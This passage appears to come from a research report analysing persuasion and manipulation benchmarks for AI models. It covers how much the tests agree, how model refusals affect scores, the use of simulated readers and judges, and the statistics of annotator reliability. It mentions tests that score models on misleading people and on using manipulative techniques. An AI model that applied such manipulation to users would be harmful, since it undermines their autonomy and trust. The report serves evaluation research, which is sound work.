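Some models refused some of the tasks, and the researchers scored refusals as zero, the same as failed attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play MakeMeSay at all, and both it and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every round of MakeMePay. When the researchers excluded refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

Models can also decline without openly refusing. In 64 per cent of its False Claim paragraphs, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false answer instead of defending it. The share of paragraphs in which a model declined, openly or not, ranged from 12 to 84 per cent, and the models with the highest shares usually had the lowest scores.

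The researchers then scored only the paragraphs that defended the false answer. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 91 per cent of these, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. The test's average correlation with the others rose from −0.26 to 0.38. These figures may overstate the ability of the models that declined most often, because those models may have defended the more plausible falsehoods. Still, the original score clearly combined a model's ability to mislead with how often it tried. Developers need that combination to predict what users will experience, but they need to measure ability separately to learn what the model could do without its safeguards.

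The type of task may also matter. The five tests of rational persuasion correlated with one another at 0.56 on average. The three reliable tests of manipulation correlated at only 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rational ones. But eight tests are too few to establish this pattern. They can be divided into groups of five and three in only 56 ways, and two of these, including the researchers' own, separated the tests at least this well, which gives the reported p-value of 0.036. The researchers also tried 17 other groupings, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.39.

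Benign Request also may not belong among the five rational tests, because it lets the model choose from a list of 15 manipulative techniques to win agreement to something harmless.

General capability explains part of the agreement among the rational tests. The researchers tested every model on knowledge and reasoning and on following instructions, then averaged the results. Scores on Subjective Opinion correlated more strongly with this average (0.90) than with scores on any other persuasion test. When the researchers removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted, the average correlation between the eight tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15, and the correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01.

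Persuasion probably requires knowledge and good reasoning, so it isn't a flaw if scores on a persuasiveness test correlate with capability. But if capability explains all of the agreement between two tests, their agreement isn't evidence that both measure persuasiveness specifically.

### Agreement about the strongest models

The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Much of the correlation in the full set arises because most tests rank the smallest models near the bottom. The lack of correlation among frontier models is a serious problem for regulators, who are mainly concerned with the strongest models.

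The figure of zero is uncertain, however. With five models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over many pairs of tests reduces the uncertainty, but every pair uses the same five models, and the tests might have agreed more on a different five. The reliabilities in the table also come from all fifteen models. They would probably be lower among five models of similar ability, just as annotators agree less when arguments are similar in quality, so noise may explain more of the mismatch among the top models.

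Experiments with real people have produced somewhat steadier rankings. In their first experiment on political views, Chen and colleagues compared four models on two issues. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 swapped third and fourth place between the issues. The chatbots argued as instructed in every conversation, so refusals did not affect the order.

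Even there, the ranking depended on the instructions. When the researchers simply asked the models to persuade, GPT-4.1 came second, raising support for its side by 17.1 percentage points. When they told the models to rely on information, its effect fell to 12.7 points and it came last.

### Simulated readers and older labels

Dementaviciute and colleagues had to change the original tests to make them comparable. In three of the originals, each model had to persuade a copy of itself, so the result depended on both its skill at persuading and its own resistance to persuasion. The new versions use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as the simulated person in all seven tests that need one, and GPT-4o as the judge in all three that need one. The findings may therefore not hold for the original tests. Sharing a simulated person and a judge should, if anything, have made the tests agree more.

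The rankings of the models depended somewhat on the simulated person. When the researchers had a Claude model play the person instead in two tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. In Reduce Meat, GPT-4.1 mini played one person who was easy to persuade and another who was hard to persuade, and the two resulting rankings correlated at −0.30. The combined score had a reliability of 0.82, even though the two people favoured different persuaders.

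Simulated people may also respond differently from real ones. In the forum study by Chen and colleagues, models playing the original poster agreed only slightly with the real posters about which replies had changed their minds. A test that reliably measures how well a model persuades GPT-4.1 mini may therefore not predict how well it persuades people.

The two tests without a simulated person still depend on older datasets of human judgements. Rationale takes its arguments from the 9,100 IBM pairs that met the 70 per cent agreement rule. The model explains why one argument is better, and GPT-4o scores that explanation by comparing it with one that GPT-4 wrote earlier, so the human labels don't decide the score. GPT-4o agreed with people's verdicts on such explanations 77 per cent of the time (kappa 0.62).

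Rewrite Text depends on human labels more directly. It takes its texts from Persuasive-Pairs, and its scoring program was trained on people's comparisons of persuasive language. Its reliability of 0.99 shows that the program's scores would hardly change with another sample of texts from the same collection. It does not show that a program trained on other annotators' comparisons would favor the same kinds of text, or that the rewritten texts would change anyone's opinion. The researchers could rule out a preference based on length as the main cause of the ranking, because removing the effect of length left the order of the models almost unchanged.

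### What averaging can and cannot fix

Averaging more answers reduces the noise in a persuasiveness score, but it doesn't change what the score measures. Suppose that one annotator's ratings have a reliability of 0.16, as in the example of Ruth and Omar, and that an experiment measures the texts' effects without error.

After allowing for noise with Spearman's formula, the table shows how well the average ratings would correlate with opinion change, for a question that is closely related to it and one that is only weakly related to it:

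| Annotators per text | Underlying correlation of 0.80 | Underlying correlation of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.30 |

One annotator's answers to the first question predict opinion change better than answers to the second from any number of annotators. With 50 annotators, both sets of ratings would have a reliability of 0.90, so agreement statistics could not show which question to use.

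Only measurements of opinion change can show that, and they require many readers for each text. If texts' true effects vary by 0.05 standard deviations of opinion, measuring them with a reliability of 0.80 would take about 1,600 readers per text, or 160,000 for 100 texts. Asking readers for their opinions beforehand can reduce that number.

Comparing persuaders takes fewer resources, but a study needs enough of them to estimate the correlation between ratings and opinion change precisely. With ten models, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.63 to 0.63.
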